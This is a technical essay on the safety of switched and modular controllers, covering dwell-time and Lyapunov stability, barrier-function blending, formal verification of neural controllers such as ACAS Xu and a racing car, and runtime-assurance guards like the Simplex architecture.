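Some natural tests of the combination would miss the problem too. Any fixed blend of A₁ and A₂ still has eigenvalues with real part −1, so a machine running on 70% of one specialist and 30% of the other would be stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) notes that stability under arbitrary switching requires every fixed blend to be stable, but that this is not sufficient. As its title states, even stability under every repeating pattern of switches is not enough. *Instability in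 the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* reports instability even when the components are stable and agree at the boundary, so a sudden change of command at the hand-over is not the only possible cause.

The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Its two paths have very different shapes, and the selector switches at the worst possible points. Real switching logic can be sound. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) analysed a system typical of aircraft, in which logic switches between two conventional controllers, and proved it stable for a realistic set of cases. Engineers had previously checked such systems only by extensive simulation.

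### Waiting between switches

One remedy is to switch less often. To calculate how much less, engineers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity V(x) that is zero at the rest point, positive everywhere else, and falls as long as the controller runs, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. Each specialist may have its own. Suppose that each specialist's V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) while that specialist acts, and that at any given state no specialist's V is more than μ times another's. A switch can then raise the value that matters by a factor of at most μ. After t seconds and N switches, the active specialist's V is at most

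μᴺ e^(−λt)

times the starting value. This bound shrinks over time if N ln μ is less than λt, which means that the average time between switches has to exceed ln μ / λ.

In the example, V₁ = 10x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10x₂² both fall at the rate λ = 2 per second, twice the rate for the distance, because they scale with its square. Either can be up to ten times the other, so μ = 10. The required average time between switches is therefore ln 10 / 2, or about 1.15 seconds, which is 23 times as long as the quarter turn after which the bad selector switches. This bound is nearly exact, although bounds of this kind are often cautious. A selector that waits 23 quarter turns, or 1.142 seconds, and then switches on an axis still increases the distance by about 0.9% per switch.

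Hespanha and Morse proved in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* that a long enough average time between switches is sufficient for stability in linear systems and a class of nonlinear ones. They allow up to N₀ + t/τ switches in any t seconds, where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ permits an occasional burst. The burst does not affect eventual stability, but it can affect safety. With N₀ = 5, the selector in the example could make five quarter-turn switches in a row and multiply the distance by nearly 250 before the machine began to settle. Engineers also cannot assume that a time that is sufficient as a strict minimum between switches is sufficient as an average. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

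A strict minimum time between switches is easy to build in. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a selector that learns which controller performs best and a filter that then holds each choice for at least τ steps, where τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ). Here κ is the largest factor by which a controller lets a deviation grow before shrinking it, and ρ is the factor by which the deviation shrinks per step. Branicky's example has κ = √10 and a decay of e^(−1) per second, which again gives 1.15 seconds. The state remains bounded whatever the selector proposes, so an inspector can leave the selector out of the stability argument. But κ and ρ have to hold from every state, and showing this for a neural specialist is about as hard as showing that it meets a contract. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) covers machines whose equations are unknown at first. Its algorithm computes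 the waiting times as it learns, and uses a known stabilising controller whenever it cannot certify the learned one.

If the bridge-inspection drone is two metres from a pier and closing at four metres per second, it will hit the pier in half a second, so a rule that keeps the wrong specialist in charge for 1.15 seconds will cause a crash. Hespanha and Morse note that in a nonlinear system the state can even become infinite before a fixed wait is over. They analyse hysteresis instead, in which the selector keeps a running error score for each of m candidates and switches only when the active candidate's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. In their linear setting this gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(2λm), where 2λ is now the rate at which old errors fade from the score. With three candidates, a margin h of 50% and a fading rate of 0.1 per second, the average is about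 1.35 seconds. The selector can replace a badly failing specialist sooner than that, because the average limits the number of switches and not the wait before each one.

*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a condition that does not depend on timing. Whenever a specialist regains control, its V must be lower than when it last gave up control. The diverging example violates this condition because V₂ is about 9 when specialist 2 hands over and about 820 when it takes over again. A selector could enforce the condition by storing each specialist's V at its last handover and refusing any switch that would violate it, provided that staying with the current specialist is safe in the meantime.

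### One Lyapunov function for all the specialists

If a single V decreases under every specialist, then μ is 1, ln μ is 0, and there is no limit on how often the selector may switch. Heemels and colleagues also give the converse, that under mild conditions any system that is stable under arbitrary switching has such a common function. Branicky's pair has no such function, because some selector makes it diverge.

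In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a simulated quadcopter. They built 81 conventional controllers that share the same function V(z) = zᵀPz, where z lists 14 tracking errors and P is a fixed matrix. They then trained a neural network to pick one of the controllers every tenth of a second. If V starts at or below a level ρ, it stays there under every controller, and the region V ≤ ρ lies inside the permitted limits on the errors. The errors therefore stay within those limits however the controllers are selected, including during training, when the selection is partly random. In 700 simulated flights that began with V at up to 90% of ρ, some with random switching, the state never left the region.

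Tsai and colleagues also trained a selector on another library. Each of its 81 controllers was stable alone, but the same program found no common quadratic function for them. Under ideal conditions, both libraries were safe in every test. With a 60-millisecond sensor delay, the certified library was safe in every run and the uncertified one in only 2%. At 100 milliseconds, neither was safe. The certificate may not be the cause of the difference at 60 milliseconds, since its proof assumes an exact model with no delay. The uncertified library's settings also ranged from 0.6 to 1.6 times their nominal values, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 in the certified library, and more aggressive controllers usually tolerate delay less well.

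Controllers can share a common function only if they are fairly alike. In this case, choosing among them reduced the hovering error by about 18% compared with one fixed controller. When Tsai and colleagues made the selector hold each choice for 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, switching fell by 46% and most of the improvement remained. Switching more often therefore brought little benefit, even though the certificate permitted constant switching.

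A common Lyapunov function also requires a common rest point. The drone's cruise specialist is designed to hold six metres per second and its inspection specialist zero, so no single function can decrease towards both speeds. Stability under arbitrary switching is therefore the wrong requirement for a controller divided by phase of the task.

### Staying inside a set

Unlike stability, safety does not require a machine to settle, but it does require that the machine never cross a limit, even briefly. Suppose both numbers in Branicky's example must stay between −10 and 10. Acting alone from the permitted state (0, 9), Specialist 2 swings out to x₁ = 27 before returning to the origin, so it is unsafe even though it is stable.

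A set of states is invariant under a specialist if the machine, once inside, stays inside for as long as that specialist acts. If the same set is invariant under every specialist, the machine stays in it under any pattern of switching, because some specialist is always acting, each one keeps the state in the set, and a switch does not move the state. This argument does not require a rest point or a minimum wait between switches. It also makes no assumption about the selector, which may be a neural network or may be faulty. The drone's specialists could all keep the set "far enough from the structure to stop in time" invariant, even though they aim for different speeds.

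Specialists often have different invariant sets, in which case a switch is safe only where the sets overlap. In the example, specialist 1 keeps the tall ellipse V₁ ≤ 100 invariant and specialist 2 keeps the wide ellipse V₂ ≤ 100 invariant. Both ellipses lie within the ±10 limits. The point (0, 9) is inside the tall ellipse but outside the wide one, so switching to specialist 2 there is dangerous.

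A selector can keep switches inside the overlap by using a clock or by checking the state. With a clock, it waits for the dwell time of 1.15 seconds, during which specialist 1 brings V₁ down from 100 to 10. V₂ then cannot exceed 100, so a switch is safe. But the circling state also passes through the overlap twice per turn, so a selector that checks V₂ ≤ 100 directly never has to wait more than about 0.08 seconds. The shorter wait matters on a machine that may need to change specialists quickly. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses a similar state-based rule, with a separate set V ≤ c for each controller, and adds a deadline for recovery.

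The state-based rule makes the machine safe but not necessarily stable. In the worst case, the selector always switches at the edge of the overlap, and the state circles within the limits forever. A drone might then keep wobbling, which would drain the battery and ruin the photographs without breaking any safety requirement.

### Averaging "left" and "right"

A soft selector avoids abrupt hand-overs by averaging commands, but the average of two safe commands may be unsafe. Suppose the drone is heading straight for a round pier with a radius of one metre, and is five metres from the pier's centre. One specialist flies forward at two metres per second and left at two, which clears the pier easily. The other flies forward and right at the same speeds. If the selector weights them equally, the sideways velocities cancel, and the drone flies straight ahead and hits the pier two seconds later.

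The average fails because the safe manoeuvres form two separate groups, one on each side of the pier, and the average lies between them. Hard selection can also fail. A selector that alternates between left and right at every step produces a fine zigzag whose overall direction is also straight ahead. Heemels and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the two motions push the state towards the boundary between their regions and the system switches between them infinitely fast as it slides along that boundary. To get past the pier, the selector has to commit to one side, and a minimum dwell time or hysteresis can make it do so.

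### When every average is safe

There is nevertheless an important class of cases in which averaging preserves safety exactly. It requires dynamics that are affine in the action, meaning that the action u enters the equation of motion only through multiplication and addition:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Let h(x) be a function that is positive or zero on the safe states and negative on the others. It is a control-barrier function if at every safe state some available action satisfies

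ḣ ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly as h shrinks. A machine that always satisfies it has h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), so h never becomes negative. Engineers mostly use this condition to filter commands before they reach the motors, but it also determines what happens to averages.

By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h·f + ∇h·g u. The condition can therefore be written as m(u) ≥ 0, where

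m(u) = a + b·u, a = ∇h·f + αh, b = ∇h·g.

At a given state, a and b are fixed, and m(u) is the margin by which action u satisfies the constraint. Now let specialists propose actions u₁, …, uₙ, and let the selector give them weights wᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. Then

m(Σ wᵢuᵢ) = a + b·Σ wᵢuᵢ = Σ wᵢ(a + b·uᵢ) = Σ wᵢm(uᵢ).

The second step uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. If every margin on the right is at least zero, the blend's margin is too, for any weights, even ones that vary from state to state. The same calculation applies to each barrier function when there are several. It also applies to Tsai and colleagues' common Lyapunov function, so any blend of their 81 controllers would have the same guarantee as switching among them.

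The theorem is consistent with the crash into the pier because its condition applies to every state that the blend can reach. Let h = d² − 1, where d is the distance to the pier's centre in metres, let the drone control its velocity directly, and set α = 1. Each specialist satisfies the constraint along its own diagonal path. But the blend takes the drone down the centre line, where the constraint limits the forward speed to (d² − 1)/(2d), or 0.75 metres per second at two metres. Both specialists still command two metres per second there, and they have violated the constraint since d fell below 4.24. Neither would have flown through these places alone, so tests of each specialist on its own flights would have found nothing wrong.

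If both specialists slowed down on the centre line, as the constraint requires, their average would slow down too, and the drone would creep towards the pier without touching it or getting past it.

Whether blending is safe also depends on which variable the specialists output. Suppose a drone has two rotors on one axis, each with a thrust proportional to the square of its speed. One specialist keeps the drone up with the upper rotor alone, and the other with the lower rotor alone. Averaging their speed commands runs both rotors at half speed, where each gives a quarter of the thrust, so together they supply half of what the drone needs to stay up. If the specialists output thrusts instead, the system is affine in the action and the average is harmless. The derivation also assumes continuous time, so a controller that holds each command for a fiftieth of a second needs extra margin.

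### Whether mixing corrects an overconfident expert

*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* argues that soft mixing lets other experts make up for an overconfident one. The evidence comes from tests of a search program that builds air-traffic controllers. The experts were trained on six small versions of the problem, and the test covered 225 versions with up to 15 aircraft and 15 altitude levels. Each expert did well only in a narrow band near its training conditions. Mixtures solved more versions than any single expert, and most of the gain came from the first two or three experts. The paper also describes a hard selector but does not compare the mixtures with it, so the gain may come from having several experts rather than from mixing them.

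A wrong choice only makes this program search longer. The program averages the experts' probabilities and takes the most probable option, so it never goes halfway between left and right, but it can still choose a compromise that neither expert preferred. If one expert gives left 0.6 and straight ahead 0.4, and another gives right 0.6 and straight ahead 0.4, the averages are 0.3 for left, 0.3 for right and 0.4 for straight ahead, so the program chooses straight ahead.

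For physical commands, the margin formula shows when the argument for mixing is correct. Suppose two specialists satisfy a barrier constraint with a margin of 1 and a third violates it by 1.5. With equal weights, the blend has a margin of (1 + 1 − 1.5)/3, or about 0.17, so the two safe specialists offset the third's violation. If the third specialist's weight rises to one half, the margin becomes −0.25 and the blend is unsafe, even though the other two still satisfy the constraint. The weighting rule in the air-traffic search program gives more weight to experts with a good record and to experts with high confidence in their answer. An expert that is wrong with high confidence therefore gains influence, unless a poor record offsets the effect.

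Mixing works best when there is one right answer and the specialists' commands scatter around it. In simulation, Agyei and Sarhadi's mixture of experts performed about as well as controllers tuned for each of its 25 systems, but each system had a single input and a reference signal to follow, so none posed a choice like the one at the pier. Averaging the commands of the drone's specialists is reasonable when they disagree about how hard to correct for a gust, but when they disagree about which side of the pier to pass, the selector should pick one side and keep to it until the drone is past.

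## Computer proofs about particular trained networks

Theorems about contracts, waiting times and invariant sets depend on premises about the specialists, for example that a policy brings the machine from any state in one set into another set. If the specialist is a neural network, somebody has to prove the premise for that network with its trained weights. Computer programs can do this for small networks. Researchers have applied them to two modular controllers, ACAS Xu and a simulated racing car, with very different methods and results.

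### What a solver can prove about one network

ACAS Xu began as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains that the ACAS X family of systems scores every possible advisory in every state and issues the one with the best score. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) note that the table is too large for older aircraft electronics, whereas the 45 networks that approximate it need about three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The networks imitate an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so the later system does not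 necessarily share their faults.

A network has 300 units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z, and outputs max(0, z), a function called a ReLU. The unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. If we knew which units were on, the network would be a linear function, and standard linear programming could determine whether any input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

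*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It proves a property by searching for a violation and finding none. The solver gives each unit two variables, an input z and an output y, and at first lets them break the rule y = max(0, z). It then corrects the pairs that break the rule, one at a time.

For example, the solver can check whether a two-unit network that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) gives an output of at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. It starts with every variable at zero. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5, then raises the first unit's y to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That unit's z is still 0, which breaks the rule y = max(0, z), so the solver raises z to 0.5 and x with it. The second unit now has z = −0.5 and y = 0, which satisfies the rule, so the solver finds the solution x = 0.5 without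 considering any on-off cases.

On a real network, some units go wrong again after each repair. After five repairs to the same unit, the solver splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. It also tracks the range of values each variable can take, which often shows that a unit must be on or must be off. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the units, they could settle all the others from the ranges. The search ends when it finds an input that violates the property, which anyone can check by running the network, or when no cases are left, which proves that no such input exists. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

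### Nine networks out of 45

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, most of which apply to only some of the networks. Two of them forbid the "no turn" advisory when the intruder is directly ahead, and the solver proved both for all 42 networks tested. The solver also proved a property about distant, slow intruders for 41 networks, which took 110 hours in total, but ran out of time on the other four. Another property failed on the only network it applied to, and the counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the lookup table that simulations had already suggested.

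Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) report in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* that nine of the 45 networks met all the constraints that applied to them. At least 35 of the other 36 broke the same property, that "no turn" should never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a network that runs after a turn may rank "no turn" last even when the intruder is distant. The other nine of the ten properties produced one known violation and a few timeouts.

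Other properties are too weak. Leino and colleagues write out one of the two about an intruder directly ahead, which applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and almost head-on, with the protected aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. They are then closing at about 1,940 feet per second and will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. The controller acts once a second and can turn the aircraft by three degrees in that time. The property therefore requires a turn only when turning can no longer help, so proving it adds almost nothing to the case that the system avoids collisions.

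Leino and colleagues also added a final layer that rearranges a network's scores whenever they violate a constraint. With this layer, all 45 networks satisfy the nine constraints that can be expressed as an ordering of the scores. It adds about a quarter of a millisecond per decision. On 5,000 test inputs per network, the layer never changed the chosen advisory, which suggests that violations serious enough to change it are rare. The corrected networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision, because none of the constraints covers what happens over a whole encounter.

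### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analyse the 45 networks, the rule that selects among them and the two aircraft as a single system. They assume favourable conditions: the sensors are perfect, the protected aircraft turns immediately and exactly as advised, both aircraft hold their speeds, and the intruder flies straight. Because these assumptions rule out sensor error and pilot delay, any collision is due to the controller or its specification.

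They change the controller by rounding the state to the nearest point on a grid before a network receives it. The controller then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a program can find out what it does on each one by running the network. This works for a network of any size or type, as long as only a few numbers describe the state. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide the collision states into cells. With a coarse grid, this takes 4 cells for position, 11 for the protected aircraft's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Multiplying by five possible previous advisories, and by two for whether the aircraft are level or converging vertically, gives 1,267,200 cells.
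2. For each cell, compute exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the equations of motion are linear and can run in reverse.
3. Find the grid squares that these earlier states overlap. For each square and each advisory that might have been in force, run the network that the selector would have chosen. Keep the square only if the network issues the advisory that leads to the collision.
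4. Repeat from the squares that remain. If none remain, no route leads to that collision. If one of them lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, outside the system's operating range, the program has found a complete route from a permitted start to a collision.
5. Replay that start with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original controller is unsafe. If they do not, make the grid finer and search again.

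Bak and Tran prove that this process must end with either a collision of the original controller or a proof that the rounded one is safe. A collision counts against the networks as designed, but a proof covers them only if the manufacturer also installs the rounding step. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table whose entries the networks compute as needed, so it still saves memory.

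### What the search found

The first attempt covered the full range of speeds and usually found real collisions in less than a minute. A collision here means that two simulated aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. In the most worrying case, a much faster intruder was coming up behind a protected aircraft flying at 114 feet per second. The protected aircraft had already moved clear of the intruder's path, but the controller then commanded right turns for almost a minute and brought the aircraft back into it.

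Another collision involved more ordinary speeds, about 76 miles per hour for the protected aircraft and 266 for the intruder. Seventeen seconds before the end of the 159-second encounter, the advisory changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder was directly behind the protected aircraft, where the angle giving its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values mean the same direction, but as network inputs they are as far apart as possible. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. The jump is not always harmful. It also occurred during the tail chase, at a distance of about 45,000 feet, without changing the advisory. All 45 networks receive the angle in this form, so dividing the controller into 45 parts did not protect against this flaw.

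Since many of the collisions involved a slow protected aircraft, Bak and Tran next restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour). This time the search ended in a proof for the rounded controller, after 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Most unmanned aircraft cannot reach these speeds. When they tried 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found that the original controller allowed a collision at 964. The aircraft were 498.5 feet apart, just close enough to count as a collision. During that encounter, the selector used ten of the 45 networks in 76 seconds, three of them for only one second each.

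The program also checks for collisions only once a second, so the proof does not rule out collisions between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,200 feet per second can cross a circle 1,000 feet wide in less than half a second. The search covers every starting position, so it would probably catch a nearly identical encounter in which a check fell during the crossing, but the proof does not establish this. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

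They also tested how well random simulation would have found unsafe encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters contained 17 unsafe ones on average, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million. Simulation also found only a narrow kind of collision, between a very fast intruder and a slow protected aircraft. In 150 million level encounters, none of the collisions had an intruder slower than 927 feet per second, whereas the search had found the one at 390 (the 266 miles per hour above). Random encounters can be used to estimate how often the controller fails under the chosen distribution of encounters, and by that measure it does quite well, but they are a poor way to find out which encounters it fails in.

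Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had already proved closed-loop safety for simpler networks inspired by ACAS X. They used solvers such as Reluplex to bound what the networks could advise, then traced every possible encounter forward in time. According to Bak and Tran, the proof for horizontal turns took 227 processor-hours with both speeds fixed, while their method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same speeds in about a minute. The slower method, however, needs no rounding and can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a slow pilot. These allowances matter because potentially unsafe encounters appeared when Julian and Kochenderfer loosened the limits on how the aircraft might move.

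### A racing car with specialists for turns

Ivanov and colleagues' racing car drives between walls 1.5 metres apart, at a constant throttle that gives it a top speed of 2.4 metres per second. Ten times a second, it measures the distance to the walls along 21 laser rays and sets a steering angle. The track consists of straight segments and left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees.

The controller has a mode for each of these five kinds of segment, but Ivanov and colleagues trained only two steering networks, one for each kind of right turn. For left turns, they mirror the laser readings and reverse the steering. On the straights they use the 90-degree network, which happens to keep the car near the middle. Three of the five modes therefore share one network, and a defect in it could affect all three. The six networks that recognise segments sometimes select the wrong mode when the car is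 far from a turn, but in the plotted simulations the controller switched to the correct mode in time.

For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks to drive one complete track. They tried three sizes, with up to 256 units per layer, and none completed a lap safely. The two specialists, with 64 units per layer, learned quickly and reliably. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded. The comparison shows that dividing the task made training easier, but not that it made the proof easier, because there was no working single network to verify.

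The proof uses the precondition and postcondition rule, with one entry region for all five modes. A car entering a segment must be within a strip 8 centimetres wide near the middle of the track and at most 24 centimetres past the start. (The proof itself used a slightly larger region, about 10 by 25 centimetres.) Its heading must fall within a 0.36-degree range, and its speed must be exactly 2.4 metres per second. The proof therefore does not cover a car that starts from rest or points half a degree to the side.

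Even this small region was too much for the verification program to handle in one piece. Ivanov and colleagues cut it into squares half a centimetre wide, which gave 1,000 proofs for each type of turn. The average time per proof was:

| Turn | Hours per proof |
|---|---|
| 90 degrees, right | 5.80 |
| 90 degrees, left | 7.08 |
| 120 degrees, right | 12.22 |
| 120 degrees, left | 11.41 |

Some took more than 60 hours. Together they took about 36,500 processor-hours, or 19 days if all 80 of the machine's cores were busy throughout.

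The neural networks took up only about 5% of this time. Most of it went on the car and its laser. If the program cannot determine exactly where the car is, it may also be unable to determine which wall a given ray hits, and it has to follow each possibility separately. The sharper turns have more open space, so more rays are ambiguous. When Ivanov and colleagues gave the controller the car's true position and mode in place of the laser readings, the two right turns took less than four processor-hours in total, compared with about 18,000 with the laser.

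Allowing for a delay in the hand-over also increased the proof's processor time about 175-fold. The controller acts only every tenth of a second, so it may notice a new segment up to a tenth of a second late, after the car has travelled another 24 centimetres. The long entry region allows for this. In a version that ignored the delay, each turn needed 20 proofs of two or three hours each, or about 210 processor-hours for all four turns.

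For the straights, Ivanov and colleagues used induction. They proved that the car reaches a certain set of headings and positions across the track, and that whenever it leaves this set, it returns further along without straying too far in between. This covers straights of any length above a minimum. The resulting theorem is that the simulated car completes any track built from the five kinds of segment, in any order and of any length. The theorem does not cover a 100-degree turn, a wider corridor, a straight shorter than the minimum, an obstacle or a second car.

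### One search or many contracts

The ACAS Xu study treats a modular controller as a single system, while the racing-car study proves properties of each mode and each hand-over. With a single search, nobody has to specify in advance what state the aircraft should be in when one network takes over from another. The program runs whichever network the selector would choose, so it finds a collision caused by a bad hand-over in the same way as any other collision. Contracts between the ACAS Xu networks would be hard to write anyway, because a network that runs for one second when the clock reaches a certain value has no task of its own to finish.

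A single search has to follow an encounter from beginning to end, though. That is feasible for ACAS Xu because an encounter lasts a few minutes at most and five numbers describe the state. A race can go on indefinitely over a track that nobody has seen yet, so a proof is possible only with the contracts.

These two studies only weakly support the idea that separate proofs also save work when one part changes. After a change to one of the 45 aircraft networks, Bak and Tran would have to repeat the whole search, but in the restricted speed range this takes half an hour. Adding a gentler turn to the racing car's track would mean retraining the network that recognises the next segment. Every existing proof includes that network, so proofs that took thousands of processor-hours would no longer apply, even though neither steering network had changed.

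### Reducing a whole journey to one step

A different way to shorten these proofs is to find a condition that is sufficient for safety and that the controller can preserve one step at a time. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, do this for a car following another in a single lane. Let x and v be the position and speed of the car, and let x′ and v′ be those of the car in front. Let b be the weakest braking the car can rely on, B the strongest braking the other car can manage, and L the length of a car. The condition is

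x + v²/(2b) + L < x′ + v′²/(2B).

In words, if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop before reaching the front car. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, with b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared (invented figures), the rear car needs 90 metres to stop and the front car about 56, so the gap must be more than 34 metres. The controller may also take up to T seconds to react, which adds the distance travelled in that time. At constant speed, half a second adds 15 metres.

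Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving machines, to show that a car never hits the one in front if every action it chooses preserves this condition, with the allowance for reaction time. The theorem holds for a journey of any length, even if reaction times vary up to T and braking varies within its limits. The remaining step is to check whether a particular network can, in any permitted state, choose a single action that breaks the condition. Bak and Tran's objection to single-step properties does not apply here, because the theorem links the single step to the whole journey.

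The stopping distances contain squared speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Prebet and colleagues used a newer verifier, NCubeV, which handles polynomials and can list all the regions in which a network fails. They analyzed two trained networks that brake, hold speed or accelerate, and found both unsafe. The analysis of the first took 3.6 hours and led to 538 crashes in the simulator's default setting. The analysis of the second, which they had trained to improve on the first, took 1.9 hours and led to 4,852. Because the verifier searches specifically for failures, the higher count does not show that the second network crashes more often in normal driving.

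An earlier attempt to do the same for aircraft shows that the condition being checked can be too strict. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019) describes, for each advisory, the region in which a later advisory can still avert a collision. The aircraft stay safe if the network, whenever possible, chooses an advisory whose region they are in. Reluplex found thousands of counterexamples, but the condition required the networks to switch between advisories at an exact point, which no trained network could be expected to do in every situation. Some of the counterexamples may therefore have been harmless, and the paper proposes a looser condition that lets the switch happen anywhere in a small region.

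Verifiers now accept more kinds of network and condition, but the standard examples are still small. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which process images, and still cites the ACAS Xu networks as a sign that it could work on real ones. Each of those has about 13,000 weights. The controller for Ly and colleagues' simulated humanoid has 2.4 million, about 180 times as many, and the humanoid has far more moving parts than an aircraft in level flight. Bak and Tran's method would handle the weights but not the moving parts, because the number of grid squares multiplies with every quantity in the state.

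### Arithmetic, simulators and sensors

A proof about a network also assumes some model of computer arithmetic. Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers, which are rounded after each operation, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it if it grew too large, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer. Bak and Tran partly avoid the problem by running the networks instead of reasoning about them. Their results still assume that the aircraft's processor rounds as theirs did, or at least that no two advisories have scores so close that a rounding difference would change which one is chosen. None of these proofs accounts for processor or memory faults.

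The model of the machine can also be wrong. Prebet and colleagues based theirs on the published specification of a driving challenge, in which "brake" means slowing down. In the challenge's simulator, the default "brake" action instead lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. A proof based on the specification would not have applied to networks trained with that default. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the agents by hand, and had to change the simulator's settings and train new networks.

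Only one of these studies, an earlier one on the racing car, involved a real machine. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained single networks, without specialists, to take a 90-degree right turn. Their verifier could handle about 40 laser rays, while the car's scanner produces 1,081. They then tested twelve networks that used 21 rays on a real car, running each network ten times for seven seconds in a corridor with the dimensions assumed in the proof. The verifier had proved seven of the twelve safe, and had failed to finish or crashed on the other five.

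Shiny surfaces can deflect a laser ray so that the scanner registers open space where there is a wall. With most of these surfaces covered, the seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five others in 45 of 50 (90%). These figures don't support the conclusion of Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving in these conditions. With the surfaces uncovered, the totals fell to 47 of 70 and 29 of 50. One verified network was then safe in none of its ten runs, and another in two of ten.

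When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, similar crashes appeared, so a later proof could in principle include this fault. They were unable to train a network that coped with it. The difficulty of a proof was a better guide to the real car's behaviour than whether the proof succeeded. For the two verified networks that did badly, the program had to cut the starting positions into slices of 0.2 centimetres, which suggests that small changes in the input had large effects. For the other five, slices of 0.5 centimetres were enough, and each network was safe in nine of its ten runs in the uncovered corridor. However, all five came from the same training algorithm, as did a sixth network that drove just as well even though the verifier crashed on it.

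## Proofs about the guard instead of the policy

A proof about a trained network covers one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat it when they retrain the network. They can avoid this by leaving the specialists unproved and putting a guard between the specialists and the motors. If they prove that the guard keeps the machine safe whatever the specialists command, the proof holds for networks of any size, any selector and any hand-over. But the guard needs a working fallback, a good model of the machine and accurate information about its state.

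### Using a component nobody can verify

The computer scientist Lui Sha described this approach, known as the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. He later explained it with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose an engineer has proved a slow sorting program correct and also has a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first. It may rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any, and a short routine checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

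Commands to a machine are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a command was right. Sha's guard checks the state that the command would lead to, and lets the command through if a simple, trusted controller could still recover from that state. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has complex new control software and a secondary controller based on the well-understood control laws of the 747. Under the new software, the aircraft should stay within the states that the secondary controller can handle.

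### The recoverable set

A set R of states is recoverable for a particular fallback if it contains no unsafe state and is invariant under that fallback. At each step, the guard does the following:

1. It measures the state x.
2. It takes the action u that the active specialist proposes, or the blend that a soft selector computes.
3. It predicts the next state f(x, u) from a model of the machine. If wind or model error makes several next states possible, it predicts all of them.
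4. If every predicted state is in R, it sends u to the motors. Otherwise it sends the fallback's action.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof by induction that the guard keeps the machine safe. Suppose the machine is in R. If the guard lets u through, it has checked that the next state is in R. If the fallback acts, the next state is in R because the fallback never takes the machine out of R. A machine that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains no unsafe states. With a guard, only the fallback has to keep the machine inside R, whereas switching freely among specialists requires every specialist to keep it inside a common set.

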